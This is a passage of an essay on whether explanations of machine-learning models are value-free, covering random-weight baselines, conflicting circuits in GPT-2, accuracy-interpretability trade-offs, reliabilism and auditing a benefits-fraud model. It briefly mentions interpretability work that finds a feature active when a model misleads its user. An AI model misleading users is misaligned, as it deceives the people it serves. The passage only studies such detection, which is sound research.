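In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for results that would look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence that AI research has a similar problem. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

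The paper's own experiments used probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. One set of probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But the researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better than those at any layer, although they came closer at later layers. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing could have credited BERT's training for a result that random weights produce about as well.

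In other tests, trained models did better than random ones. Probes identified parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. In another small language model, the representations of place names already contained much information about where the places were before any layer had processed them, but the trained model's final layers made this information easier to extract than random layers did.

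The remedy is a statistical test. If a researcher makes *B* random copies and *k* of them score at least as well as the real network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*)

If none of 100 copies matches the real network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Researchers can run this test whatever they think of the model's uses, but someone still has to decide how small *p* must be.

The test can rule out an explanation that describes nothing in the network, but it gives no basis for choosing between several that do describe something. The paper shows this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The table shows which proposed circuits match the network's output when any part outside the circuit is switched off.

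| Circuit | Matches in normal runs | Matches when a researcher sets A to 1 | Matches when a researcher sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Three circuits fit the network's normal runs perfectly: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Only the combined circuit passes every test in the table, but a preference for small circuits would rule it out. That preference also wouldn't decide between A alone and B alone, since swapping the two parts doesn't change the network. More interventions are enough to choose between the three circuits here, but in a large network researchers may not know which interventions to try.

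The paper proposes that researchers specify three things: the questions an explanation must answer, the candidate explanations, and a measure of error. The best explanation is then the candidate *e* with the lowest average error,

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. If several candidates tie, researchers should report them all. They should also report how uncertain the result is and how large the error remains, since the best of a bad list may still be a bad explanation.

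Both sides of the dispute can use this proposal. The paper says that once researchers have fixed the three choices, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem", as the separation view requires. But it also says that no set of choices is correct independently of the purpose of the research, and it concedes that someone could choose the questions and candidates so that a favourite explanation comes out best. For example, a company could leave every explanation that mentions race off the list of candidates. The paper requires researchers to report the list so that readers can see what it leaves out, but someone still has to decide what goes on it.

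### Do real circuits conflict?

Evidence from trained language models matters more than evidence from a two-part network, which is easy to rig. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and they might submit a circuit as part of this. Mahale looked for circuits for the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and varied seven settings, such as how to switch off a part and how to measure error, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement for the regulator.

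Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour mainly to the network's early layers, and the next most common (28%) to its late layers. Combinations that used the same measure of error still led to different statements 59% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but statements about circuits of the same size still differed on which layers mattered 27% of the time. In the same comparison, statements about random circuits differed 38% of the time, so the method had found something real, but not reliably enough for an audit.

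Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other. They do if each is meant to describe the whole mechanism, but both could be true if each describes one of several routes to the answer, like the claims that A and B each suffice in the tiny network. The mistake would then be submitting one route as the full explanation.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers a more reassuring interpretation of such results. Its experiments, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varied the inputs but not the task, and found circuits with different parts that did the same job. This suggests that researchers were sampling from a set of interchangeable circuits. Mahale tested whether this could explain the conflicting statements, but found almost no agreement in function between the circuits. The two studies varied different things, so each may be right about its own case.

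The number of explanations that fit may also depend on the behaviour being explained. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. But two standard ways of switching off neurons gave completely different results for the same neurons, so the number of alternatives may partly reflect the method.

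These results show that a company with a reason to prefer one explanation could often find reputable settings that produce it. They don't show that moral values are involved, since nobody has a moral reason to prefer setting a neuron to zero over replacing its activity with a sample from another run.

### Searching for a privileged explanation

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data and choose among them by qualities such as simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this approach to explanations of neural networks. They cite two research teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for how the same model performed the same task. To help settle such cases, they draw up an Explanatory Virtues Framework from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. The virtues include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and the ability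 to explain many observations together. A good explanation should also be falsifiable and "hard to vary", meaning that no small change to it would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a quality of an explanation as a virtue only if it reliably indicates truth, so all their virtues are epistemic values by definition. They distinguish these virtues from what researchers happen to value in practice. If the virtues always picked out one explanation, inspectors could choose it without any moral judgement. But the framework includes three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) bases its whole criterion on short descriptions and still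 allows people to start from different prior assumptions. Disagreements about which measure or assumptions to use are about evidence and method, and people can have them without disagreeing about ethics.

The best recent evidence for a privileged way to divide up a network comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), which divides the network's weights into parts, instead of its activations. For any input, only a few parts should matter, and switching off any combination of the others should not change the output.

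Without this requirement, a method could invent a separate part for every training example and switch on only that part when the example appears. It would reproduce every output perfectly without describing how the network works. The requirement rules this out because, if the irrelevant parts can be on or off in any combination, the invented parts interfere with one another and spoil the output.

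Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They ran the method four times, allowing eight times as many parts in the largest run as in the smallest, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts. With transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, the number of features grew roughly in proportion to the number allowed. So at least one method finds a number of parts that the experimenter did not choose. This counts against the idea that feature splitting is inevitable, although a different method might find a different number.

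The experimenter still has to decide how strictly to apply the requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts that would disrupt the output. After 20 steps the disruption was modest, but after 320 it was nearly 50 times as large. Requiring that no search ever succeed would exclude some explanations they consider valid. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest looking at which changes people realistically want to make to the model and which inputs they care about. They add that anyone who calls the parts the network's true mechanisms must first accept that true mechanisms exist outside toy examples.

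### From goals to moral values

Even the most determined search for a privileged explanation has ended up consulting people's purposes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* moves from this kind of dependence to the conclusion that explanations are value-laden:

1. The best explanation depends on how much precision a person needs.
2. How much precision a person needs depends on that person's goals.
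3. So the best explanation depends on values.

The argument is valid if "values" covers anything a person wants. But the entanglement view concerns non-epistemic values, and the linguist studying grammar only wants knowledge. An engineer who wants a model to be cheaper to run has a non-epistemic goal, but hardly a moral one. The argument needs the further premise that the goal rests on a moral judgement to reach a conclusion about moral values. To refute the separation view, it must also show that inspectors cannot leave this judgement to whoever asked for the inspection.

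People with opposite moral aims often need the same explanation. Suppose an engineer wants to strengthen a model's refusal to help build weapons, and a criminal wants to remove it. Both need to know which parts of the network produce the refusal, and to about the same precision. The explanation they need depends on the change they plan to make, not on whether it is right.

The further premise is more plausible when the goal contains a moral term. A safety team that wants to rule out harmful outputs has to decide, for example, whether a novelist's accurate description of a poisoning counts as harmful. Such decisions determine which outputs carry the extra weight *w*, and so which explanation has the lowest error. As with SHAP's settings, a regulator could fix the list of harmful outputs and the value of *w* in advance, but the engineers would have to consult the regulator about any case the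 list did not cover.

However, much research on the insides of networks begins without a fixed question. A researcher may look through thousands of features, notice one that seems to be active when a model misleads its user, and only then decide what to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its framework because the work is meant to find hypotheses. The researcher can fix a question afterwards and test the hypothesis on new data, so the moral concern that drew attention to the feature need not affect the result. But nobody can examine 34 million features by hand, so if researchers report that they found nothing dangerous, a reader needs to know which dangers they looked for.

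## Whether accuracy and interpretability can be balanced without moral values

An organisation that cannot explain a complex model well enough can instead use a simpler one that people can follow. Many philosophers and computer scientists believe that simpler models are usually less accurate. If so, a hospital would have to decide how many extra wrong diagnoses to accept in return for a model that its doctors understand, which looks like a moral decision.

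Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that people who build machine-learning systems must make trade-offs that reflect their values. His main example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. As Grote and Buchholz summarise his argument, developers face trade-offs when they define the problem, choose the data, balance accuracy against interpretability, pick a definition of fairness, and decide how to present the outputs and how much to disclose about the system in use. Biddle thinks some of these trade-offs would remain whatever future research achieved, though he does not commit to which ones.

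If the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability depends on non-epistemic values, those values affect how inspectable a model is before any inspector sees it. Grote and Buchholz say that the received view in the philosophy of machine learning is now that such trade-offs do depend on non-epistemic values. They do not claim that models are value-free, but they argue that in some settings people can choose between accuracy and interpretability on epistemic grounds alone.

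### Two conditions for a trade-off

Grote and Buchholz hold that a trade-off exists only if two conditions are met:

- **T1:** Someone has to choose between two aims that they cannot achieve together.
- **T2:** The choice is hard, because each option is better in some relevant respect and neither is as good as the other in all of them.

For example, a government that tests a policy with a randomised trial gets the best evidence of the policy's effects, but it leaves some participants with what seems to be the worse treatment. If another kind of study gave equally good evidence without this unfairness, the government would have no trade-off to make. It would also have none if the trial itself were fair to every participant.

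Grote and Buchholz assume for the sake of argument that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict, but they know of no proof of this. In 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score generally cannot satisfy certain definitions of fairness at the same time. A similar proof about interpretability would be hard to construct. Accuracy has a precise definition, based on the average distance between a model's predictions and the true values on data not used in training, but interpretability means different things for different models. People can follow a linear model because it is a weighted sum, and a decision tree because it sorts cases into simple groups.

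### Having both

Rudin denies that courts have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Grote and Buchholz report that her three-rule model predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) supports her. In that study, a simple linear model was as accurate as COMPAS, which collects 137 features, and COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. If the same three rules are both accurate and interpretable, a court that uses them does not face T1 and does not have to decide how much accuracy to give up to provide the defendant with an explanation.

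Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, so somebody has to decide which decisions count as high-stakes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes them as decisions where even one false positive or false negative could be too many. It mentions that during the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a private company's black-box model. A great deal depended on the reading for someone with asthma who was deciding whether to go outside, though a healthy person might have thought it mattered little.

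Calling a decision high-stakes is therefore a value judgement, but it only gives engineers a reason to look for an interpretable model. Whether they can find one as accurate as the black box is a factual question. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* complains that most people who use machine learning never look for one. Looking takes time and money, so a company may report a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when it has only decided not to pay for the search.

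Rudin's approach works best on data that fit in a table and have meaningful features, such as age. The brightness of one pixel in an X-ray means nothing to a doctor, so for images Grote and Buchholz turn to networks that learn prototypes, typical parts of the training images. Barnett and colleagues used this design in 2021 to classify masses in mammograms (breast X-rays). The network compares parts of a new image with its prototypes. It shows the radiologist which areas it used and how closely they resemble a prototype, so the radiologist can compare its reasoning with their own.

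Grote and Buchholz admit that this changes what "interpretable" means, because the model is still a deep neural network, neither simple nor linear. A radiologist can see that the model treated two masses as similar without being able to tell in what respect. Its accuracy was also only close to that of the best models. If the small difference is real, T1 still holds, and somebody has to decide whether the explanations are worth the extra mistakes.

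### When one aim clearly matters more

T2 fails if one option is plainly better for the task. Grote and Buchholz's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Biologists would like to understand how proteins fold as well as predict the result, but Grote and Buchholz say biologists are not close to that understanding. For now, biologists can treat AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses to test in the laboratory. The most accurate model is therefore the best choice, even though nobody can follow how it works.

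The conflict may also ease with time. Engineers can use knowledge distillation to train a simple model to imitate a complex one, which might keep most of the accuracy in a form people can follow. When Grote and Buchholz wrote, nobody had tried this with AlphaFold, and they expected it to be difficult.

The value-free ideal allows researchers to put prediction before understanding, because that is a choice of research goal, and a laboratory test can catch a wrong structure before anyone relies on it. In a hospital, however, doctors need to know when to distrust the model as well as wanting accurate diagnoses, and they often have to treat the patient before anyone can check the diagnosis. Grote and Buchholz point out that the model that scores best in a benchmark competition may not be the best one for a clinic. A hospital should care about how many mistakes remain after doctors have used the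 model.

### Counting the mistakes that doctors catch

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for cancer. An opaque model gets 800 of them wrong and an interpretable model gets 1,000 wrong, so the opaque model is more accurate (92% against 90%). But doctors can follow the interpretable model's reasoning, which lets them catch 300 of its mistakes, leaving 700. The hospital would then get both fewer errors and a model its doctors understand. Grote and Buchholz mention this possibility, but they doubt that the evidence for it is good enough yet.

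The calculation assumes that doctors catch none of the opaque model's mistakes. If they caught more than 100 of them by examining patients themselves, the opaque model would again lead to fewer errors. The calculation also assumes that doctors never overrule the interpretable model when it is right. If they wrongly changed 150 correct diagnoses, they would end up with 850 errors.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that people catch so many mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could follow a simple model still failed to correct it. Kaur and colleagues found in 2024 that people who used interpretable models became overconfident in the predictions, even when these were obviously wrong. In a 2026 experiment with eight versions of SHAP, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found more confidence without a reliable gain in accuracy, although they tested explanations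 added to a model, not models simple enough to follow.

If these findings applied to doctors, interpretability would have little epistemic value in a clinic, and the hospital would have no epistemic reason to give up accuracy for it. Grote and Buchholz do not accept this conclusion yet. They worry that the participants were rarely experts, and they point out that the participants were using the models for the first time. Too much information may have overwhelmed them, and this effect could fade with practice. Only long-term studies could show whether it does. Grote and Buchholz would accept the conclusion if several meta-analyses of realistic studies found no benefit from interpretability.

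So far, the hospital needs only facts about what doctors do. But 700 errors are not necessarily better than 800, because the errors may be of different kinds:

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Interpretable model with doctors | 500 | 200 | 700 |

Let a missed cancer count as much as *w* false alarms. The opaque model's weighted total is 200*w* + 600, and the interpretable model's is 500*w* + 200. The opaque model is better when

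200*w* + 600 < 500*w* + 200, which is the same as *w* > 4/3.

A hospital that thinks a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm should choose the opaque model, because its weighted errors total 2,600, against 5,200 for the interpretable model. The interpretable model is the better choice only if the hospital considers a missed cancer at most slightly worse than a false alarm, and few patients would accept that weighting.

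Counting every error once amounts to setting *w* at 1, and a hospital that chose its model this way would be treating a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equally bad. Someone might still call this method neutral and purely epistemic. Karaca holds that a learning algorithm that weights all errors equally simply serves accuracy. Sterkenburg replies in *Values in Machine Learning* that epistemic reasons do not force anyone to measure accuracy that way. His reply seems right, since a person who wanted only true beliefs might still care more about some truths than others.

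The hospital can avoid the question if one option is better for both kinds of error. Suppose the doctors' corrections had left 150 missed cancers and 550 false alarms. The total would still be 700, but the interpretable model would be better for any positive *w*. People who disagree about how bad a missed cancer is could then agree on the model. If they also care how the errors are spread among patients, the interpretable model would have to do at least as well for each group, such as patients with darker skin in a test for melanoma.

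### What a well-specified purpose contains

Grote and Buchholz claim that people can resolve the trade-off epistemically if a model's setting and purpose are well specified. In the hospital, "detect cancer" is too vague to give a value for *w*. Making the purpose specific enough, as in "detect cancer, and count a missed case as ten false alarms", requires somebody to make the value judgement first.

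Their claim is therefore true if it means that engineers can choose a model on epistemic grounds once somebody else has stated the purpose in enough detail, but it is false of this hospital if it means that nobody has to make a moral judgement. Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may have no epistemic solution. They recommend spelling out how two aims conflict, identifying the epistemic and moral values behind each, considering a wide range of uses, and asking which modelling choices would remove or ease the conflict. A hospital that did this might find that it did not have to choose between the two aims, or that it needed a value for *w* and had never asked anyone to set one.

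They describe their paper as part of a movement that gives epistemology methodological priority over ethics, and Grote has applied the idea to healthcare more widely. When a doctor and a model make a wrong diagnosis together, for example, ethicists worry about who is responsible. In a 2024 paper on the subject, Grote instead asks for rules for combining the two judgements and resolving disagreements between them, so that doctors keep their authority as experts.

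This order of work is sensible because better evidence can show that a moral dilemma was unnecessary, but the rules still involve moral judgements. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about whether a patient has cancer. A rule that requires a biopsy whenever either of them suspects cancer will miss fewer cancers than a rule that requires one only when both do, but it will cause more false alarms. Epistemologists can estimate the number of missed cancers and false alarms under each rule, but the hospital still has to make a moral judgement to choose between them.

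Grote and Buchholz also limit their argument to supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known answers. They leave out foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of varied data and then perform many tasks. They say that even accuracy is unclear for these models, because it is hard to tell what a model has worked out from what it has memorised, or to say where its predictions stop being accurate. Chatbots that give medical advice raise a further difficulty, because an answer may contain only true sentences but leave out a warning. Someone has to decide whether that omission counts as an error before anyone can measure the chatbot's accuracy.

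### Whether learning itself involves values

Up to this point, both sides have taken it for granted that accuracy is an epistemic value. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, asks whether even a superhuman engineer, with no interest in money or status, could build a value-free algorithm. She thinks not, and adapts her argument from feminist philosophy of science:

1. Any finite set of data fits more than one conclusion.
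2. So anyone who draws a conclusion that goes beyond the data has to rely on assumptions that the data do not supply.
3. People cannot choose or justify these assumptions on purely epistemic grounds.
4. So learning from data involves non-epistemic values.

Philosophers call the first premise underdetermination. Suppose an engineer knows that *y* is 1 when *x* is 1, and 2 when *x* is 2. The rule *y* = *x* fits both points, but so does *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). When *x* is 3, the first rule predicts 3 and the second predicts 5. Most people would choose the first rule because it is simpler, but the two points don't show that it is true.

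For the third premise, Johnson draws on Helen Longino, who denies that epistemic and non-epistemic values can be sharply separated. Scientists usually want a new theory to be consistent with accepted ones. Longino points out that some feminists prefer novelty, because accepted theories have helped to hide or excuse the oppression of women. People who are content with those theories have a political reason to prefer consistency. Johnson thinks similar reasoning applies to an engineer who picks a simple model over a flexible one. To justify the choice, the engineer will probably have to mention what the program is for and where people will use it, and these depend on social and political facts.

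Johnson also argues that a value that looks epistemic can carry social values. In 1992, American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. About twenty years later, researchers found that women were being prescribed nearly twice the appropriate dose, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Treating all patients as one kind was simpler, but Johnson thinks it seemed natural only because society treated men as the standard case.

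The Ambien case is good evidence that a social assumption can be mistaken for simplicity. It is weaker evidence that accuracy involves social values, because the single dose was a mistake by ordinary scientific standards. It rested on a false belief about women's bodies that blood tests could have disproved, whatever the researchers' politics. A defender of the value-free ideal can say that the researchers should have cared more about accuracy. Johnson could answer that this does not explain why nobody checked for so long, but that objection concerns which questions scientists ask.

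She also uses Rudner's argument to say that there is no such thing as accuracy on its own. A program that recognises people 70% of the time may be good enough to switch on office lights, but not to stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. However, this example is about when to accept a model, and the program's accuracy is 70% in both uses.

Sterkenburg accepts the first two premises but criticises the step from them to values, because the assumptions that fill the gap may be ordinary beliefs about the subject. His example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. They designed it on the assumptions that a feature useful in one part of an image, such as a short curve, will probably be useful in another, and that shifting or slightly distorting a digit does not change which digit it is. They made both assumptions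 because they thought images were like this, which is an epistemic reason.

The general method of learning also has an epistemic justification. Suppose an algorithm picks, from a limited set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Mathematicians have proved that if there are enough examples, drawn independently from the same source, this model will very probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the set. Engineers still have to choose the set, and other theorems show that no set works well in every possible situation. But engineers can base their choice on what they know about the problem, as LeCun and colleagues did.

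Johnson connects her argument to David Hume's problem of induction, the difficulty of justifying any inference from past cases to new ones. Sterkenburg replies that if nothing can justify such inferences, moral values cannot either, so a lack of epistemic reasons does not show that moral reasons fill the gap.

Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees with Johnson that algorithm design inevitably involves non-epistemic judgements. LeCun and colleagues could not train their network by counting misclassified digits, because their method needs an error measure that changes smoothly with the weights, so they used the average squared error. They also had to choose random starting weights. Both choices were made partly for convenience, and others would have been reasonable. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with social and ethical values. They are non-epistemic, but it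 would be an exaggeration to call the use of squared error a moral choice.

The main weakness of this partial defence is its narrow scope. Sterkenburg looks mostly at the learning algorithm and sets aside the choice of data and the decision to accept the trained model, where moral judgements are most likely. He also sets aside inductive risk, although he says that philosophers generally consider it the best argument against value-free algorithms. He admits that engineers cannot neatly separate the algorithm from the rest of the work, and that social considerations therefore plausibly affect its design too. Patients and defendants deal with the trained model, so they gain little from knowing that there were good epistemic reasons for one stage of its production. An inspector gains more, because an inspector can check those reasons. For example, if the network had misread digits whenever they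 were slightly off-centre, LeCun's team would have had to admit that the design had not worked as intended.

### Trust without transparency

Perhaps a hospital can keep the more accurate model and find another basis for trusting it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends one such basis, which he calls computational reliabilism. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if it tends to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, so a good record on a few easy cases is not enough.

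Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. A supporter of transparency would justify the result by tracing how the system linked the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells. Durán would look for what he calls reliability indicators, which are evidence from outside the system. Some concern technical performance, such as tests against clinical data and the past success of the search method. Others concern how well experts have built scientific knowledge into the system, and whether the wider community has debated and replicated its results. People trust microscopes for similar reasons, even if they cannot explain the optics.

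Durán argues that high accuracy alone does not justify believing a model's output. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result reflected some real pattern in the photographs. But whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no scientific theory connects it to the distance between their eyes. Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing the network's classification of a stranger.

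Durán also thinks that transparency would not have helped, because the functions that produced an output cannot justify it. But inspecting a network can still reveal a reason to reject its outputs, as when saliency maps showed that Wang and Kosinski's network relied on makeup and hairstyle. Durán acknowledges that a defender of explanation methods could say something similar about the criminality network.

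*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) extends reliabilism to the explanation methods themselves. Rudin objects that explanations added after training only approximate a model. Oh answers that scientists can still learn from them if they treat the results as hypotheses and test them by experiment. Oh also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods such as SHAP can do no better than guessing at some questions about a network's behaviour, so the tests have to suit the task. Like Grote and Buchholz, Oh considers only supervised learning.

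Reliabilism reduces the need to sacrifice accuracy for interpretability, but trusting a model still involves value judgements. Durán says that how much weight an indicator deserves depends partly on the non-epistemic values and goals at stake. He also discusses Humphreys's worry about errors that are serious but too rare to affect the statistics. A model that is right about 9,990 of 10,000 patients is reliable by any ordinary measure, even if the other ten die because of its mistakes. Someone has to decide whether "mostly true" is good enough, both for this model and for the opaque model that gets 800 of 10,000 patients wrong. A patient can learn from the opaque model's record only that she has an 8% chance of being one of the 800.

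## A framework that puts values into every stage of inspection

A model's good record gives a patient a reason to trust it, but few patients could check whether the record is genuine or whether the tests covered cases like theirs. Russo and colleagues address this problem as part of their plan to bring values into every stage of a model's life cycle. They call their framework "epistemology-cum-ethics" to signal that both fields matter equally. It shifts the focus from trusting an AI system's output to trusting the process behind it, and from assessment by experts to assessment that includes everyone else.

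### Trusting the process

The first change builds on computational reliabilism, Durán's theory that people can justifiably believe the outputs of an opaque system if it is reliable. Russo and colleagues apply the idea of reliability to the whole process of designing, building and using a system. Engineers ordinarily validate a model by comparing its outputs with known answers. What Russo and colleagues call "holistic model validation" also covers how people produced the model and those answers.

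A hypothetical benefits-fraud model shows why this matters. A city pays benefits to 10,000 single parents and 10,000 other households, and 3% of each group, or 300 households, commit fraud. Investigators visited half of the single parents but a tenth of the others, so they caught 150 single parents and 30 other households. The city's files list everyone else as honest. A model trained on these files will learn that single parents are five times as likely to commit fraud. It will pass a test on other files from the same archive because those files contain the same mistake.

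An inspector who asks how the city chose whom to visit can find the fault. The city could then check 1,000 randomly chosen households from each group, and it would find about 30 frauds in each. This is a strong argument for inspecting the process, but it does not support the entanglement view, because the files were factually wrong and someone who did not care at all about single parents could have discovered that.

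### Questioning an expert

Most people cannot carry out such a check themselves. In *Responsible AI for Research*, Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor describe this as the complication that Russo and colleagues raise for computational reliabilism. A good assessment should include many kinds of people, but those without technical training can seldom verify that a process is reliable. They have to rely on considerations about values, such as whether the designers took care and whether the institution's incentives favour a reliable system. Mussgnug and colleagues add that direct verification is often hard even for technical experts.

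For help with this, Russo and colleagues turn to argumentation theory, the study of how people support and criticise claims. An argument from expert opinion has a simple form:

1. This person is an expert in a subject.
2. The expert asserts a claim that belongs to the subject.
3. So the claim is probably true.

The conclusion is provisional, and a listener can test it with critical questions. Suppose the city's engineer tells a claimant that the model does not treat single parents differently. The claimant could adapt six questions that argumentation theorists commonly use:

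- **Expertise:** What experience does the engineer have with models like this one?
- **Field:** Is this a claim about software, or about welfare law or family life?
- **Opinion:** Did the engineer say that the model ignores family status, or that single parents and others get similar scores?
- **Trustworthiness:** Would the engineer or the company lose money by admitting a fault?
- **Consistency:** Do other experts who have examined the model agree?
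- **Evidence:** Which tests support the claim, and may anyone else see them?

A claimant can ask all of these questions without knowing how to program. The question about what exactly the engineer said may be the most useful, because a model that doesn't use family status can still give single parents higher scores, for example by using the number of adults at an address.

How much the questions achieve depends on who is talking to whom. Either person may or may not be an expert, so there are four possible pairings:

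| Person asking | Person answering | What the questions can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Engineer | The auditor can repeat the tests and challenge the methods |
| Claimant | Engineer | The claimant can look for vague answers, conflicts of interest and missing evidence |
| Auditor | Claimant | The auditor can learn what an entry in the files means, such as that three changes of address were stays in a women's shelter |
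| Claimant | Caseworker | The claimant can find out whether the caseworker is only repeating what somebody else said |

The best argument for including non-experts comes from the conversation in which an auditor questions a claimant. The claimant knows something about the data that the engineers do not, so excluding her would make the inspection less accurate as well as less democratic.

### Taking someone's values as evidence

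When claimants use the engineer's incentives to decide what to believe, values seem to have entered the assessment of evidence. But a fact about someone's values is still a fact. Suppose a claimant initially gives the claim "this model is reliable" a probability of 0.5. An independent auditor would always call a reliable model reliable, and would mistakenly say the same of 20% of unreliable ones. After hearing the auditor's favourable report, the claimant should raise the probability to

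0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

The company that sold the model would also call every reliable model reliable, but it would say the same of 80% of unreliable ones. Its favourable report should therefore raise the probability that the model is reliable only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56. The claimant has used the company's wish for profit as evidence without judging whether that wish is good or bad. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept this, just as a historian can take account of a witness's loyalties without sharing or condemning them.

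Whether the designers worked "with care" is harder to check. If care means documenting each test, an auditor can look for the documents. If it means giving enough thought to the people whom the model might harm, the auditor has to decide which people and how much thought, and that moral judgement would affect how much the auditor trusts the model. The judgement can also mislead, because a considerate team may build a bad model, and a company that knows auditors look for signs of care can learn to display them.

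### A benefits-fraud model at each stage

Russo and colleagues develop their framework from the designers' point of view, asking how to build values into the whole process in a way that every "salient actor" (everyone with a relevant part in it) can inspect. Their first version presents this as a complement to ethical assessments made after a system is finished, which may come too late to change its data or purpose.

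At the design stage, people decide what the model should predict and which records it should learn from. During implementation, they build the software and connect it to the city's files. Caseworkers then use the scores to make decisions, and somebody assesses the results. The first version also draws on Creel's account of transparency, so inspectors would want to know the model's rules, how the code carries them out and what happened on a particular claimant's file.

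The table applies the framework to the fraud model. Each cell contains a question about knowledge followed by one about values.

| Stage | A claimant could ask | An auditor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Do the files count an honest mistake as fraud? Why does the city look for people who get too much and not for those who get too little? | How did investigators choose whom to visit? How many innocent households may the city investigate to catch one fraud? |
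| Implementation | Are the details about me correct? Should the city be using my medical records for this? | Does the software match the design? Who accepted the remaining errors, and on whose behalf? |
| Use | Which entries raised my score? Why should my payments stop before anyone has heard my side? | How often do caseworkers wrongly follow the score? Is it fair to expect them to decide a case in ten minutes? |
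| Assessment | How many innocent people did the model flag? What does the city owe them? | Does the model work on randomly chosen households? Which mistakes would be bad enough to stop using it? |

The questions about knowledge and values often depend on each other. The city cannot decide what it owes innocent people until it knows who they are, and it may never count them unless somebody thinks it owes them something. This is a good practical reason to ask both kinds of question together. Russo and colleagues support the framework with philosophical arguments, which cannot show how well the questions work in practice. A city could test this by planting known faults in a test model and comparing how many of the faults people find with and without the questions.

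### Values in the process and values in the explanation

Suppose the auditor gets all the answers and writes this explanation: "The model flagged the claimant because she had moved three times. It learned to treat moves as a warning sign from files in which investigators had mostly visited single parents. The city set the alarm threshold low because it considered missed fraud worse than needless investigations." The last sentence reports a value judgement, but everything in the explanation is factual, and an auditor could write it whether or not they agreed with the city's policy.

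The framework therefore shows only that a full explanation of a decision often has to mention other people's moral judgements, and that ethicists and engineers may find more faults if they work together. Someone who holds the separation view can agree with both points, because neither implies that the explanation itself should make moral judgements.

The framework does make it harder to say where an explanation should end. An engineer explaining only the model can stop at the number of moves, but explaining the process could mean going back to the investigators' visits, the manager who ordered them, or the politicians who promised to be tough on fraud. All of these contributed to the result, and where the engineer stops affects who appears responsible. The engineer can tell the city which entries raised a score without making that choice. But if the city asks for an explanation of "the process",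 the engineer may have to decide whose conduct to include, and evidence alone will not settle that.

### When people's values conflict

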